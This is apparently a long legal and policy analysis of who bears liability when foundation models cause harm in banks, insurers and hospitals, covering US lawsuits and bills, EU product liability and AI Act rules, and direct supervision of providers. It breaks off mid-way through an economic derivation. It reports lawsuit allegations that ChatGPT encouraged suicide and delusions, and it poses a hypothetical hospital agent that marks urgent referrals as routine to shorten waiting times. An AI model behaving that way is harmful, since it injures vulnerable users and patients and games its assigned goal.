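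OpenAI faces a larger group of cases. In August 2025 the parents of a teenager who had killed himself sued the company, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged him. OpenAI responded that the boy had a history of mental illness, which bears on whether ChatGPT caused his death. Seven more suits followed on a single day in November 2025. In December the estate of a woman killed by her son also sued, alleging that ChatGPT had supported his delusion that she was plotting against him.

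Eight state attorneys general also sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, after Florida sued in June, Tech Policy Press reported in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026). The eight allege that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. According to their complaints, the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI says it has built strong protections for young users and wants to work with the states. Like the Texas attorney general's case against Pieces Technologies, these suits concern what a company told people about its product, but they are too recent to show what courts will accept.

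Each of these claims would be harder to make if a regulated firm stood between the provider and the injured person. OpenAI designs the ChatGPT app, writes its standing instructions, decides who may use it and advertises it to the public. If a bank uses the same model in its retirement assistant, the bank does most of those things. Its customers may never learn which model it uses, so they cannot easily claim that the provider's advertising misled them. A provider can also point to terms that require the bank to check the model's answers, whereas no firm has that role when a teenager uses ChatGPT directly.

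The chatbot suits also concern deaths and psychological harm, so the plaintiffs in the fatal cases do not face the economic loss rule. These suits would help the injured patient more than the savers. She would cite *Garcia* to argue that the summary tool is a product and that the model is a component of it. The provider would reply that a doctor was supposed to review the summary. Even if she won, the provider might recover its losses from the customer that bought the model, if the customer's indemnity covers the claim.

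### Laws that would move the line

Federal and state lawmakers have proposed both expanding and limiting providers' liability. Federal bills that Congress has not passed by 3 January 2027, when its current term ends, will lapse.

| Measure | Effect on the provider | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| RISE Act | Protects it when professionals use its tool, if it publishes certain information | Introduced in June 2025; apparently not passed |
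| AI LEAD Act | Lets injured people sue it under federal product liability rules | Introduced in September 2025; apparently not passed |
| SAFE AI Act | Makes it liable for its models' unintended actions against third parties | Discussion draft |
| California SB 813 | Originally offered a defence to developers with certified models | Apparently not passed |
| Illinois SB 3444 | Protects it from liability for certain catastrophes, on conditions | Apparently not passed |
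| California AB 316 | Stops it from blaming the AI's autonomy | In force since January 2026 |

Senator Cynthia Lummis, a Republican from Wyoming, introduced the RISE Act. It would protect developers from civil lawsuits over errors when a "learned professional", such as a doctor or lawyer, uses their tools to serve a client. In return, developers would have to publish a description of the model and its design, tell professionals about its known limitations and failures, and keep this information up to date. The protection would not cover recklessness, fraud or deliberate misconduct.

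The idea resembles the rule for prescription drugs, under which a manufacturer that properly warns the doctor usually does not have to warn the patient. It suits risks that a professional can act on, such as a drug's danger in pregnancy, because the doctor can avoid prescribing the drug to pregnant patients. But a doctor who knows that a tool sometimes omits allergies still cannot tell which summary is missing one. In the allergy case, the RISE Act might leave the patient with claims only against the doctor, the hospital and perhaps the integrator. The hospital would at least gain information that federal rules will soon stop requiring from the makers of health-record software. The Act would not affect the retirement assistant, which answers customers directly rather than through a professional.

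State bills have offered developers protection on other terms. California's SB 813, from Senator Jerry McNerney, originally gave developers a defence against claims for personal injury and property damage if an approved private body had certified their model. That would have weakened the patient's claim but made little difference to the savers, who already have almost no claim. Illinois's SB 3444 covered only the most advanced models and only disasters on the scale of 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of property damage, so it would not have affected a claim by one patient.

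The AI LEAD Act would change the position of banks and hospitals the most. The bill, sponsored by Dick Durbin, a Democrat from Illinois, and Josh Hawley, a Republican from Missouri, would classify AI systems as products and let people sue developers for defective design, failure to warn and broken promises about the product. A deployer could also be liable if it substantially modified the system or deliberately misused it.

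As introduced, the bill counts financial injury as harm, so the savers might be able to sue the provider. It would also stop developers from unreasonably limiting their liability in contracts with deployers. A bank could then challenge a cap of twelve months' fees, which it currently has to accept or negotiate away. Much would depend on what courts considered unreasonable, and on whether a bank's own instructions and documents amounted to a substantial modification, as providers would argue they usually do.

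The SAFE AI Act is less developed. *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), from the AI policy news outlet Transformer, describes it as a discussion draft with one Republican backer. The draft would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for their models' unintended actions. This liability seems to cover an agent that deceives borrowers more clearly than an assistant that gets a date wrong, though a court could read "unintended actions" to include both. Most of the measures would take effect after 18 months, and the draft would not override stronger state laws.

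California's AB 316 already bars defendants that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026) reports that Connecticut has adopted a similar rule for employers, which since October 2026 can no longer use AI as a defence to discrimination claims. AB 316 would have ruled out the argument that the tribunal attributed to Air Canada, and it applies to providers and integrators as well as deployers. Under AB 316, defendants can still raise other defences, including those based on causation, foreseeability and the fault of others. For example, a provider sued in California over the omitted allergy could argue that the doctor should have asked the patient.

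## European Union product liability and the AI Act

New European Union rules that apply from 9 December 2026 treat software as a product. Anyone physically harmed by defective software, such as a patient injured by a clinical AI tool, will be able to bring a strict liability claim against the companies that made it. US courts have left it uncertain whether such a claim is available. The EU rules do not cover people who lose only money. A second law, the AI Act, imposes safety duties on each company in the supply chain and provides for fines, but not compensation.

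### Software as a product

The European Union's new liability rules are in *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), known as the Product Liability Directive, which replaces a 1985 directive. A directive sets out what national laws must achieve, and each member state passes its own law to achieve it.

Software counts as a product however the customer gets it, so a foundation model counts even if it runs on the provider's servers. Information, such as the content of an e-book, is still not a product. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a newspaper was not a defective product merely because its health column wrongly advised readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for hours instead of minutes. A provider could argue that a model's answer is also just information. The injured person would reply that the defect is in the software that produced the answer, which seems the better argument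 because the directive's preamble describes software as able to cause damage "through its execution".

The Directive does not cover free and open-source software that its developers supply outside any commercial activity. An integrator that builds a product on such a model is liable for the model's defects, but the model's developers are not. A hospital that chooses a free model to control its updates may therefore leave its patients with fewer companies to sue.

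The Directive originally applied to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, but the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) brought the start date forward by a day. The 1985 rules still apply to products placed on the market earlier. Providers replace their models so often that the new rules should soon cover most models in use, although companies may dispute which rules apply to a 2026 model inside a tool launched in 2027.

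Many member states were late in preparing their laws. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) sorted all 27 in August:

| Progress by August 2026 | Member states |
|---|---|
| Law adopted | Croatia, Hungary, Lithuania |
| Draft law prepared | Belgium, Cyprus, Czech Republic, Denmark, Finland, Germany, Italy, Netherlands, Poland, Slovakia, Slovenia, Sweden |
| First steps taken | Austria, Bulgaria, Estonia, France, Ireland, Latvia, Romania |
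| No known public progress | Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal, Spain |

Germany, Slovakia and the Netherlands were aiming to adopt their laws in the autumn, so more countries have probably adopted theirs by now. In a country that misses the deadline, an injured person generally cannot enforce the Directive directly against a private company. National courts must interpret existing law in line with the Directive as far as they can, but an old statute that clearly covers only physical goods may leave them little room to do so.

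### The injured patient

Only people can claim under the Directive, so a hospital or bank cannot use it to recover its own losses. It covers death and personal injury, including medically recognised psychological harm. It also covers the loss of data that the owner does not use professionally, and damage to property unless the owner uses it only for work. A person who suffers such damage can recover the resulting financial losses.

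Suppose a hospital in Lithuania buys a newly released summary tool in 2027. As in the US example, the tool omits a patient's penicillin allergy, and the drug leaves her with brain damage. Her care and lost earnings come to €3 million.

The integrator is the tool's manufacturer and is liable for defects in the whole product, including the model. The provider is liable as the maker of a component if a defect in its model made the tool defective. If both are liable, the patient can demand the full €3 million from either. If the provider is based outside the EU, she can also claim from any importer or authorised representative it has in the EU.

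The provider has a defence if it can prove that the fault lay in the integrator's design or instructions. If the integrator's code sent the model only the last five years of notes, and so left out the note recording the allergy, the provider should escape liability. If the model received that note but omitted the allergy from its summary, the provider might blame the integrator's instruction to keep every summary under 200 words, but it would have to prove that the instruction caused the omission.

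If the hospital buys a finished tool, it is not a manufacturer, so the patient would have to sue it under national medical law. If the hospital built the tool for its own use, it would count as a manufacturer and face strict liability too.

The Directive does not reduce a manufacturer's liability to the patient when someone else, such as the doctor, also contributed to the harm. The integrator cannot make a defective tool safe by telling doctors to check every summary, because the lawmakers wrote that warnings are not enough. They also wrote that foreseeable use includes some misuse, such as a user's lapse of concentration.

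A contract cannot exclude or limit liability to the injured person. A provider's statement that its model is not intended for diagnosis could still be relevant, because a court considers a product's instructions when deciding whether it is defective. But if the provider knows that hospitals use the model on patient records, that use is foreseeable regardless of its terms.

### What the patient has to prove

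The patient must prove that the tool was defective, that she was harmed and that the defect caused the harm. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires. It is unclear how courts will apply this test to software that people know makes occasional mistakes. Suppose the tool omits one serious allergy in 10,000, while doctors reading the same records miss five. The provider could argue that the public cannot expect better. The patient could reply that people expect a medical summary to include a life-threatening allergy every time. If courts accept the provider's argument, strict liability for AI errors will be much closer to negligence.

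The Directive requires the court to order the companies the patient is suing to disclose relevant evidence once she has shown that her claim is plausible, for example by producing the old note and the summary that omits it. The order must be proportionate, and the court can protect trade secrets, but it can also require a company to compile its evidence in a form she can understand. These rules do not cover companies outside the lawsuit, so she would have to sue the provider as well as the integrator to get the provider's records this way.

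She can also rely on several presumptions, which the companies can try to rebut. The court must presume that the product was defective if:

- the company fails to disclose the evidence it was ordered to produce
- the product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm
- an obvious malfunction in ordinary use caused the harm.

If the patient establishes a defect and her injury is typical of that kind of defect, the court must presume that the defect caused the injury. An allergic reaction after a tool omitted the allergy would be a strong example.

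Another presumption applies where proof is excessively difficult for technical or scientific reasons, even after the companies have disclosed their evidence. The patient then has to show only that a defect, or its link to her injury, is likely. The lawmakers gave machine learning as an example of complex technology. They also wrote that a claimant need not explain how an AI system works, though she might have to in the United States. Reed Smith notes that Finland and Sweden have proposed less demanding wording for this presumption, which may conflict with the Directive because states generally cannot make their rules stricter or more lenient.

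### Updates and unexpected behaviour

Under traditional product liability, a manufacturer can usually escape liability by showing that the defect arose after the product left its control. A provider that can still update its model remains in control of it, so it cannot use this defence if the defect comes from an update, from the way the model learns, or from the lack of an update needed to keep the model safe. If the tool began omitting allergies after the provider changed the model in June, the provider could not escape liability by proving that the March version worked. The patient would need more evidence than a better later version to prove that the March version was defective.

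The rules could also apply to an alignment failure that injures someone. For example, a hospital might tell an AI agent to shorten waiting times, and the agent might mark urgent referrals as routine. The European Union's lawmakers wrote that a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable when that behaviour causes harm. A patient whose cancer treatment came too late would not have to show that the agent's provider intended the behaviour or was careless.

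The provider could still try the development risk defence, which protects a manufacturer if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge available. The test is based on the most advanced accessible knowledge rather than the provider's own, and the relevant period lasts as long as the provider controls the product. Published research on similar behaviour in other models would therefore make the defence harder to use. Member states can exclude the defence in some circumstances, and Reed Smith reports that Finland will continue to do so.

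### The refused borrower

Now suppose a Lithuanian bank uses a credit tool built on the same foundation model. The tool misclassifies a freelance designer's regular income as one-off payments, and the bank refuses her a €30,000 loan. She borrows the money elsewhere for five years at 12% instead of 6%, and pays about €5,240 more in interest.

The borrower has no claim under the Directive against the bank, the integrator or the provider, even if the model was clearly defective. The lawmakers stated that pure economic loss, privacy violations and discrimination do not create liability by themselves. This resembles the US economic loss rule. If she developed medically recognised depression, she might try to claim for that injury, but she would have to show that the credit tool lacked the safety people expect of it.

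Other laws may help her against the bank. EU consumer credit rules that apply from 20 November 2026 let a consumer ask for human intervention, an explanation and a review when a lender assesses them automatically. If the tool disadvantaged her because of her sex or ethnic origin, she could rely on discrimination law.

Under data protection law, a lender's supplier can sometimes be responsible for a credit decision. In a 2023 case about SCHUFA, a German agency that calculates credit scores for banks, the Court of Justice held that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if the lender relies heavily on it. But SCHUFA produced scores as its own business, whereas a model provider usually processes data on the bank's instructions, so a borrower would find it harder to hold the provider responsible for a refusal of credit.

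| | Injured patient | Refused borrower |
|---|---|---|
| Loss | Brain damage, with €3 million in care and lost earnings | €5,240 in extra interest |
| Who answers to the regulator | Hospital for its care, integrator for a tool that counts as a medical device | Bank for its lending |
| Claim against the institution | National medical law | Credit, discrimination or data protection law, if the bank broke it |
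| Claim against the provider under the Directive | Yes, if the model was defective and caused the injury | No |
| Who can recover the loss from whom | Companies that share liability can claim from each other, subject to their contracts and national law | Bank mainly has its contract |

Whether an AI tool's maker is liable for a wrongly refused insurance claim depends partly on the kind of harm the refusal causes. A family that cannot repair its home after a refusal has lost only money. A patient who becomes sicker because a health insurer's tool wrongly refused an operation has suffered a personal injury, and might be able to claim compensation from the tool's maker.

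### Who pays in the end

The ban on limiting liability protects only the injured person, so the companies can still divide the cost between themselves by contract. If the integrator pays the patient €3 million and its contract caps the provider's liability at €400,000, the integrator may have to bear the other €2.6 million.

If the patient sues the provider instead, the provider must pay her in full. It may then demand the money from the integrator if the integrator agreed to indemnify it against claims about products built on the model. But if the integrator is bankrupt, the provider bears the loss. The Directive therefore gives providers a reason to care whether their customers have enough insurance.

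An integrator might be able to challenge the cap. The Directive expressly allows an integrator to waive its right to recover from a small software company, in order to support innovation by such firms. The integrator could argue that a large provider should not get the same protection. The provider would reply that the Directive otherwise leaves recourse to national law and does not mention caps, so the outcome may differ between countries.

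A health insurer that has paid for the patient's care may have an easier claim than the integrator. Someone who takes over an injured person's rights, by law or by contract, can also sue under the Directive. Unlike the bank's AI insurer in the earlier example, the health insurer should not face a liability cap, because the patient never agreed to one and no contract could have limited her rights under the Directive.

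### What the AI Act requires from each company

The AI Act applies directly in every member state. Its strictest rules cover "high-risk" systems, including those that assess people's creditworthiness or set prices for life and health insurance. The credit category excludes tools that only detect financial fraud. Medical devices that contain AI can also be high-risk if they need an outside assessment. The insurance category would not cover the Canadian insurer's tool for drafting decisions on home insurance claims, and it probably would not cover a health insurer's tool for refusing treatment, since that tool does not set prices.

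Providers of general-purpose models, which include foundation models, already have duties towards the companies that build on those models. *Article 53*, in the European Commission's official online text of the amended Act, requires a provider to give these companies enough information to understand the model's capabilities and limitations and to comply with the Act. The provider does not have to reveal trade secrets. Models released under a genuinely open licence are exempt unless they pose systemic risks.

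The detailed list of what a provider must include is weaker than this general duty. The European Commission's *Annex XII* lists items such as the model's intended tasks, size, input formats and licence, and the type and origin of its training data, but not test results or known failures. Regulators can demand the test results, but an integrator that wants them has to argue that it cannot understand the model's limitations without them. Article 53 does not entitle a hospital or bank that buys a finished product to any of this information from the model's provider.

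A company's duties under the Act depend on its role. Hogan Lovells' *AI regulation in financial services* explains that a bank that builds its own credit scoring system is usually both its provider and its deployer, while a bank that buys one is usually only a deployer. Under the European Commission's *Article 25*, a deployer or integrator also becomes the provider of a high-risk system if it puts its own name on the system, modifies it substantially, or uses an ordinary system for a high-risk purpose. The third condition would apply to a bank that bought a general-purpose assistant to summarise emails and then used it to score loan applicants.

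The company that first supplied the system then stops being responsible for it as a provider, but it has to help the new provider. Amendments passed in July 2026 specify that it must supply technical documentation, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and give access for testing. Banks and hospitals have struggled to negotiate for these things elsewhere. The original provider has no such duty if it has clearly specified that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one. A provider could therefore avoid the work by adding a sentence to its terms, and a bank that ignored the sentence would have all of a provider's duties but no right to the original provider's help.

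Under a separate rule, a company that supplies a model for someone else's high-risk system and the system's provider must agree in writing on the information and technical access needed to comply with the Act. This rule has no equivalent opt-out, although a model provider that bans high-risk uses may deny that it supplied the model for one. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which contains the July amendments, added fines for breaching either rule. For a large company, they can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

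Deployers of high-risk systems have duties of their own, which the European Commission's *Article 26* sets out. A bank using a credit scoring tool must:

- follow the provider's instructions and assign competent staff to oversee the tool
- make sure that any input data it controls is relevant and representative
- monitor the tool, report serious incidents and stop using it if it appears dangerous
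- keep the logs under its control, generally for at least six months
- tell applicants that it uses the tool in decisions about them.

A bank can meet the monitoring duty by following the governance rules already in financial services law. A deployer must also assess how a credit or insurance pricing tool will affect people's fundamental rights before first using it. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing, the assessment covers who will be affected, the specific risks to them, human oversight and what the deployer will do if something goes wrong.

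The refused borrower would therefore learn that the bank had used AI, but neither she nor the bank would gain a right to compensation from the provider. The Act matters more to the injured patient. If the tool is high-risk and breaks one of the Act's safety requirements, such as the requirement to keep logs, the Product Liability Directive may require a court to presume that the tool was defective.

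### Dates after the 2026 amendments

The July amendments postponed the high-risk rules because the technical standards that companies need in order to comply were not ready. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* (2026) compares the old and new deadlines.

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | Duties of general-purpose model providers, including Article 53 |
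| 2 August 2026 | Powers of the EU's AI Office to enforce those duties |
| 9 December 2026 | Product Liability Directive, for products placed on the market from this date |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules for credit scoring and for life and health insurance pricing, originally due in August 2026 |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk rules for AI in regulated products such as medical devices, originally due in August 2027 |

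The postponement also covers the information-sharing duties in Article 25 and the deployer duties in Article 26. Until these duties apply, an integrator that wants to know how a model fails must rely on Article 53 and its contract. For medical tools, patients cannot use a breach of the high-risk rules to establish a defect until August 2028, though other safety laws may already help them.

Systems already on the market when the rules begin are exempt until their design changes significantly. If a vendor sells one copy of a credit tool in November 2027, it can go on selling the same design without meeting the new requirements. Replacing the tool's foundation model could count as a significant change. If it does, the exemption may give vendors a reason to keep an old model when a safer one is available. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design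 has not changed.

### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

In September 2022 the European Commission proposed a second liability law, the AI Liability Directive, alongside the revised product rules. It was meant to help people like the borrower. The directive concerned national fault law, under which the injured person must prove carelessness or another breach of duty, and it could have applied to any loss that national law compensates, including financial loss and discrimination.

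Its two main provisions would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems suspected of causing harm, and presume a causal link between a company's fault and what the AI system did. For instance, if the borrower proved that an integrator had broken a duty to test its tool on freelancers' incomes, and the breach had probably influenced the result, she would not have had to prove exactly how it led to her refusal. She would still have had to prove her loss.

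In February 2025 the Commission announced in its work programme that it would withdraw the proposed AI Liability Directive because it expected no agreement. Several governments doubted that the law was needed, and the Commission had made simpler regulation a priority. Some critics suspected American pressure because the US vice-president had criticised European AI rules in Paris that week, but the Commission denied that such pressure had influenced its decision.

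Supporters of the proposal argued that the Product Liability Directive left out many of the harms AI is most likely to cause, such as unfair refusals of loans and jobs. They also thought that 27 different fault laws would create uncertainty for victims and for small companies that sell across borders. Axel Voss, the German member of the European Parliament who led the Parliament's work on the proposal, opposed withdrawing it and argued that uncertainty would benefit the largest technology companies.

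Opponents, including technology industry groups, replied that companies already faced the AI Act and stricter product liability, and that a third law would raise their legal and insurance costs. Kosma Złotowski, a Polish member who drafted an opinion for the Parliament's internal market committee, considered the proposal premature. On this view, lawmakers should first see how the other two laws work and whether national courts can adapt.

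The argument against the withdrawn proposal is convincing for physical injuries, where the Product Liability Directive now gives patients more than the proposal would have. It is weaker for purely financial losses, which neither remaining law covers. But the proposal would have helped the borrower less than its supporters implied, because it would not have required any country to compensate such losses.

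National law still governs that question, and the answers differ sharply. French law requires anyone whose fault causes damage to compensate for it, even if the damage is purely financial. A French borrower could sue the provider if she could prove that it was at fault and that its fault caused her to be refused credit. Germany's general negligence rule protects interests such as health and property but does not cover purely financial loss. A German borrower would have to show more, such as the breach of a law meant to protect people in her position. German courts have not yet settled whether the AI Act is such a law.

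## Supervising the provider directly

Financial supervisors usually influence an AI provider only through the banks and insurers that buy from it. However, laws in the European Union, the United Kingdom and the United States let them supervise some suppliers directly. The EU and UK laws are recent and mainly address outages and cyber attacks. The US law dates from 1962, when banks were starting to share computers for their bookkeeping.

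| | EU: Digital Operational Resilience Act | UK: critical third parties regime | US: Bank Service Company Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | EU supervisors designate the supplier as critical | The Treasury designates the supplier as critical | The supplier performs certain services for a bank |
| Powers | Demand information, investigate, inspect, recommend changes | Make rules, demand information, investigate, give directions | Regulate and examine the service as if the bank performed it |
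| Penalties | Daily payments for failing to cooperate | Public censure, limits or a ban on serving financial firms | Action in some circumstances, with unsettled limits |
| Customers protected | Banks, insurers and most other financial firms | Banks, insurers and other financial firms | Banks |
| Suppliers designated | 19 | 9 | The Act does not use designation |

None of these laws covers suppliers to hospitals, and the US one does not cover suppliers to insurers.

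### The EU's list of critical providers

The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, sets rules for how financial firms manage technology risk. It also lets the EU's supervisory authorities for banking, insurance and securities markets designate technology providers as critical. Business Quarter's *European regulators consider direct AI supervision* (2026) explains that the criteria include a provider's systemic importance, its role in essential financial activities and whether firms have suitable alternatives. A provider could therefore qualify even if each bank pays it fairly little.

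In November 2025 the authorities designated 19 providers, including Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft, but not Anthropic or OpenAI. At a conference in Paris on 2 December 2026, officials indicated that specialist AI developers were likely to meet the criteria in future but gave no timetable. Marc Andries, DORA's joint oversight director, indicated that AI companies had expressed interest in joining the framework. Supervision might help them sell to cautious banks.

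For now, EU supervisors can reach these developers' models only through the designated cloud companies that host them. If a bank rents an Anthropic model through Amazon's cloud, supervisors can examine how Amazon runs and secures the service. But Amazon did not train the model, so it can tell an inspector little about why the model gives wrong answers. Google differs because it trains its own models and sells them through its own cloud.

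Supervisors may also struggle to reach the company that holds the evidence. Some of the designated companies are EU subsidiaries of American groups, and *Risk managers question US reach of Dora third-party list* (Clancy and Pielichata, 2026) reports doubts about how much control this gives regulators. The subsidiary that signs a bank's contract may not have the model's training records. DORA allows inspections outside the EU only if the provider consents and the local authorities do not object.

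A provider that withholds information or obstructs an investigation can face a daily penalty of up to 1% of its average daily worldwide turnover, for up to six months. For a provider with a turnover of €36.5 billion a year, that is at most €1 million a day, or about €180 million in total. The penalty is meant to force cooperation, not to punish bad service. If supervisors recommend that the provider test its model more thoroughly, it can decline and explain why. National supervisors can then, as a last resort, order banks to stop using the service, which could hurt the banks as much as the provider.

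### The UK's slow start

In the UK, the Treasury can designate a supplier if its failure or disruption could threaten the stability of the financial system or confidence in it. The Bank of England, its Prudential Regulation Authority and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) then oversee the supplier jointly. Their rules took effect in January 2025, but the Treasury did not designate any supplier for another eighteen months.

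After an Amazon outage disrupted several UK banks in October 2025, the House of Commons Treasury Committee asked why the Treasury had not yet designated Amazon. In a January 2026 report on AI in finance, the committee urged the Treasury to designate the AI and cloud providers that the industry depends on.

The first four designations, of Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle, took effect on 13 July 2026 (Stanciuc, *UK names Microsoft, Google, Amazon, Oracle 'critical'*, 2026). In November the Treasury added five more, including BlackRock and Bloomberg (Wraight, *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties*, 2026). None of the six companies named here specialises in training foundation models, so the Treasury has done more to meet the committee's request on cloud companies than its request on AI.

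As in the EU, some UK designations apply to subsidiaries. International Adviser's *UK watchdogs to oversee tech providers operating in UK financial services* lists Microsoft Ireland Operations, for example, rather than its American parent. UK and EU authorities agreed in January 2026 to cooperate on overseeing critical providers, which should help when both oversee the same company.

### The US Bank Service Company Act

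US regulators do not need to designate a supplier before examining it. When a bank outsources certain services, its federal regulator can examine that work as if the bank were doing it on its own premises. In November 2025, the OCC reminded suppliers of this power when it asked for views on their dealings with community banks, according to Hudson Cook's *OCC requests feedback on community banks’ engagement*.

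It is unclear whether the Act covers foundation models. The Act lists sorting cheques, calculating interest, preparing statements and other "clerical, bookkeeping, accounting, statistical, or similar functions". A regulator could argue that an AI assistant answering customers' questions does clerical work. The provider could reply, as it might to a discrimination claim, that it only supplies a general tool. An integrator that sells a finished banking assistant would find that harder to argue.

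So far the agencies have paid more attention to core service providers, the companies that run the systems in which banks record accounts and transactions. On 11 September 2026, they proposed new guidance for banks on third-party risk and issued a joint statement that the OCC described as clarifying how they supervise core providers, according to Newsroom America. The regulators said these companies sometimes give banks little transparency and can disrupt the banks' checks on suppliers (Campbell, *Regulators propose new guidance on core providers*, 2026).

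Small banks often have to accept this treatment. PYMNTS's *Community Banks’ Biggest Third-Party Risk Is the Vendor They Can’t Replace* (2026) explains that they have few realistic alternatives and may face fees for switching providers. Banks make similar complaints about foundation model providers, but a company that only supplies models is not a core provider, so the agencies would have to decide separately to examine it.

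### A model that stays online but gives bad answers

Regulators describe the EU and UK regimes mainly as protection against disruption. The European Banking Authority presents DORA oversight as a response to "rising global cyber challenges" in the title of its event *The first two years of DORA Oversight*. The UK designations are meant to reduce the risk of cyber attacks and outages, according to The Express Tribune's *UK to regulate cloud service providers Microsoft, Google and others* (2026).

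These are serious risks. The first annual report under DORA attributed a third of technology failures to third parties (Walker, 2026, *Third parties cause third of ICT failures, Dora report shows*). But in the earlier example, the bank's retirement assistant gave 40,000 customers the wrong deadline without any outage or attack.

That error probably would not count as a technology incident under DORA, which defines one as an unplanned event that compromises the security of a firm's systems. The bank might therefore have no duty under DORA to report it. But DORA also requires supervisors to assess how a critical provider ensures the security, availability and "quality" of its services. If supervisors designated the model's provider as critical, they could rely on the word "quality" to ask how often the model makes errors about tax rules and what the provider does about them.

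The UK regulators might intervene if the same model misled customers at many banks. Nikhil Rathi, the FCA's chief executive, said of critical suppliers that "a single failure can reverberate across the financial system". A shared error could damage public confidence even if every system kept running. The regulators' rules require a critical third party to manage changes to its most important services, which could help if an unannounced update caused the error. But a $25 million loss at one large bank alone would be unlikely to threaten the financial system.

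The US Act is the easiest to apply to bad answers. A regulator can ask whether a bank's own staff give customers correct information, so it should be able to ask the same about a supplier that does this work for the bank. But the US may be the least likely to use its law this way, because its regulators have excluded generative AI from their model risk guidance and told examiners to concentrate on material financial risks.

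A supervisor that did examine providers could find errors that individual banks miss. A bank that checks 500 answers will probably miss an error that appears once in a thousand. If 20 banks each check 500 answers and send the results to their supervisor, the supervisor has 10,000 answers and can expect to see the error about ten times. This works only if the banks ask similar questions and the instructions each bank gives the model do not change its answers much. The supervisor could then ask the provider whether it knew about the problem and which other customers it affects.

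The bank would still bear most of the loss. None of these laws requires a provider to compensate a bank or its customers, or removes the liability cap in the provider's contract. The UK regulators stressed that financial firms remain responsible for managing their suppliers, and EU firms keep their duties under DORA. Evidence from an investigation could help the bank prove that the provider broke its contract, but US examination findings are generally confidential, so the bank may not be able to use them in a lawsuit.

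### The industry's proposal and the objections

In May 2026 four trade groups for banks and financial technology companies proposed using the Bank Service Company Act to make suppliers more accountable. The Consumer Bankers Association's *Third Party Risk Management* (2026) sets out their case. It followed a private roundtable that included current and former regulators, large banks, Anthropic and Fiserv, which provides core systems to banks. The participants did not necessarily endorse the proposal, and banks have an interest in having regulators do more of the checking.

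The groups argue that a bank cannot credibly threaten to leave a supplier when only a few companies provide cloud services and foundation models. They recommend that regulators consider accepting reports from banks about suppliers that refuse to provide necessary information. A pattern of refusals could help regulators choose which suppliers to examine. The groups also encourage regulators to consider model risk in these examinations, which would address a model's bad answers more directly than a cyber security check would.

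Direct supervision would matter more under another of the groups' recommendations, which would make banks responsible for checking only their direct suppliers and those suppliers' programmes for managing subcontractors. A bank that bought its assistant from an integrator would not have to investigate the company that trained the model. This is realistic, because the bank has no contract with that company. But unless regulators examined the provider, only the integrator would be expected to check the model, and it may have no more access than the bank would.

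Roundtable participants objected to relying on the Act in the near term because agencies have too few examiners, it is unclear which suppliers the Act covers, and large technology companies do not fit easily into a system built for banks. It is also uncertain whether an agency could issue a "matter requiring attention", a formal instruction to fix a problem, to a supplier that is not a bank.

The trade groups reply that most of these obstacles are a matter of priorities. More than 4,000 US banking organisations already have to assess their suppliers, and each has fewer resources and less bargaining power than the agencies. If 4,000 banks each spent 50 hours investigating the same model provider, they would spend 200,000 hours in total. Twenty examiners working full-time for six months would spend about 20,000. Each bank would still have to test its own use of the model, but would not have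 to repeat questions about training and known failures.

The reply is convincing on the number of examiners but less so on their expertise. An examiner who knows how to inspect a data centre may not know how to judge a model's test results. The trade groups themselves say that even a cooperative AI vendor may be unable to fully explain how its system was developed. Regulators could start with questions that do not require that explanation, such as whether the provider tells banks about updates and known errors.

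Despite their criticism of suppliers, the groups do not recommend relying on the Act immediately. They want agencies to study how to modernise it and, if its powers prove inadequate, to ask Congress for more. They suggest that, in the meantime, regulators announce they are prepared to examine suppliers that repeatedly refuse reasonable requests. The threat might improve cooperation without any examinations, but it would probably lose its effect if suppliers kept refusing and regulators never examined them.

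Supervision can also give banks false confidence. A bank that sees a provider on an official list might do fewer checks of its own, although designation means only that the provider is important. UK rules therefore forbid a critical third party from suggesting that its designation is an endorsement.

UK regulators are seeking views until 19 January 2027 on how to recover the cost of overseeing critical third parties, according to Financial News' *Regulators seek views on how to recover cost of overseeing cloud providers* (2026). If providers pay, they may pass some of the cost on to customers, including those outside finance.

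Voluntary certification would be a milder alternative. According to *Planned FDIC standards for tech vendors may help small banks* (Lucy, 2026), the FDIC is in early discussions with bank trade groups about a body that would certify technology providers. The four trade groups also support certification, along with a standard set of questions that suppliers would answer once for all banks. This could save small banks a lot of work, especially with start-ups that are willing to cooperate but don't know what banks need. A large model provider that refuses to share its test results could decline to apply, unless enough banks made certification a condition of buying.

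## Whether the split weakens the provider's incentive to align its models

Under the usual contracts, a model provider pays only a small part of the losses its model causes at a bank, insurer or hospital. A company that pays for only part of a harm has too little financial reason to prevent it. Customers can partly correct this by paying more for safer models, but that works much better for errors they can see than for alignment failures. Nobody appears to have measured how much the split changes what providers spend.

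### How much the provider spends

Suppose a provider spends x on making its model safe and the deployers spend y on their own checks. The probability of a failure is p(x, y), which falls as either side spends more, and a failure causes harm H. The best outcome for everyone together has the lowest total cost:

x + y + p(x, y)·H

Each additional dollar the provider spends lowers the probability of failure by −∂p/∂x, which prevents H·(−∂p/∂x) of expected harm. Spending another dollar is worthwhile as long as it prevents more than a dollar of expected harm, so the efficient level of spending is where H·(−∂p/∂x) = 1.

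A provider that bears only a share s of the harm minimises x + s·p(x, y)·H instead. It stops where:

s·H·(−∂p/∂x) = 1

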